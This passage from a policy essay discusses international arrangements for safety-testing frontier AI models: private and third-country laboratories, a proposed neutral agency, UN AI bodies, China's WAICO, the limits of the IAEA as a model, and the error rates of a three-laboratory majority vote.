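Requiring every test to be listed in a public register before it starts would expose this. So would having the accreditor assign the laboratory at random.

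Private testers lower the risk that testing is a pretext for taking secrets, but they do not remove it. They have no foreign policy, and one that leaked a client's secrets would soon lose its business. But a laboratory must obey the government of the country where it works. China's intelligence law requires organisations to assist the security services, and American authorities have legal powers to obtain data from companies. A developer would be safest if a laboratory from a third country ran the test on the developer's own premises. Governments and companies in both countries have begun to use outside evaluators, but the two governments have taken no joint step towards accrediting them.

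### A neutral agency

The other Just Security article, *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, ends by proposing a neutral, technical international agency whose assessments "all governments would defer to". The United States would invite China to help build it and develop standards for both countries' models. Of the five arrangements, this would most fully answer the objection to unilateral results, because China would help choose the tests. The article suggested extending the invitation at the September dialogue, but the agreements both sides announced that month did not include such an agency.

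The United Nations, to which nearly every country belongs, has two AI bodies, but neither tests models. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise existing research without prescribing policy, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others. The panel could report that several laboratories had found the same weakness in a model, but it has no laboratory and no right to demand access.

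China supports both bodies and generally prefers the UN to play the central role, according to AI Safety in China. At a Security Council meeting in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". Trump made a similar objection in Shenzhen in November, when he spoke against "globalist regulation", although Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that he also said he and Xi both want regulations. A technical agency might still be compatible with the American position if it only reported results and left each government to act on them, but it would not be if governments had to defer to it.

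China has also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya, but no Western or strongly Western-aligned country, according to India's World.

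WAICO has a council, a secretariat and a mandate that covers technical standards, interoperability, open-source software and help for developing countries. Published descriptions of the mandate do not mention testing or certifying models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes WAICO as mainly a source of infrastructure and training for poorer countries. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the think tank CEIAS, thinks it may be a mistake to see WAICO chiefly as a body that sets norms.

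An essay on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues for a stronger WAICO, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with treaty powers to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. But China founded and hosts WAICO. If WAICO gained these powers in its present form and found that GPT-6 Astra had failed its tests, Washington would complain that a rival had chosen the tests, as Beijing does about CAISI's reports on Chinese models. The United States could join and help write the rules, as Wong and Fedasiuk recommend for international AI bodies in general, but nothing suggests that this administration will.

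The IAEA also has limits as a model for an AI agency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, to accept the agency's inspections, and those two countries have volunteered only some civilian sites. When the IAEA finds that a country has broken its obligations, it reports the case to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. The agency has been most useful for checking countries that gave up nuclear weapons, but an AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, which have the strongest models.

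A neutral agency would reduce the danger that one rival uses a safety test to take another's secrets, but it would also collect the secrets of every developer it tested. Although UNSCOM was an international body, the United States used it to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services. An AI agency would need its own permanent staff, and it would be safer if it never held a copy of the weights.

Governments could get part of the benefit with one trusted laboratory in a third country. Suppose that an American, a Chinese and a third laboratory all test the same model and the majority decides. If the American and Chinese laboratories always favour their own side, their votes cancel out. The third laboratory then decides every case, with its ordinary error rates of 5% and 20%. If all three are honest and make mistakes independently, the majority does better than that:

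safe models failed: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

dangerous models passed: 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%.

Each rival would have a strong reason to pressure the third country, so it would have to be one that neither could easily coerce. Singapore has an experienced institute that has taken part in a double-blind test of a Google model, but it belongs to the American-founded Network. Kenya belongs to the Network and has also signed the WAICO agreement, though it would probably need help to test the strongest models. Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have proposed such a panel. To use one for closed models, each would have to let the other's laboratory test its companies' systems, with the weights staying where they are.
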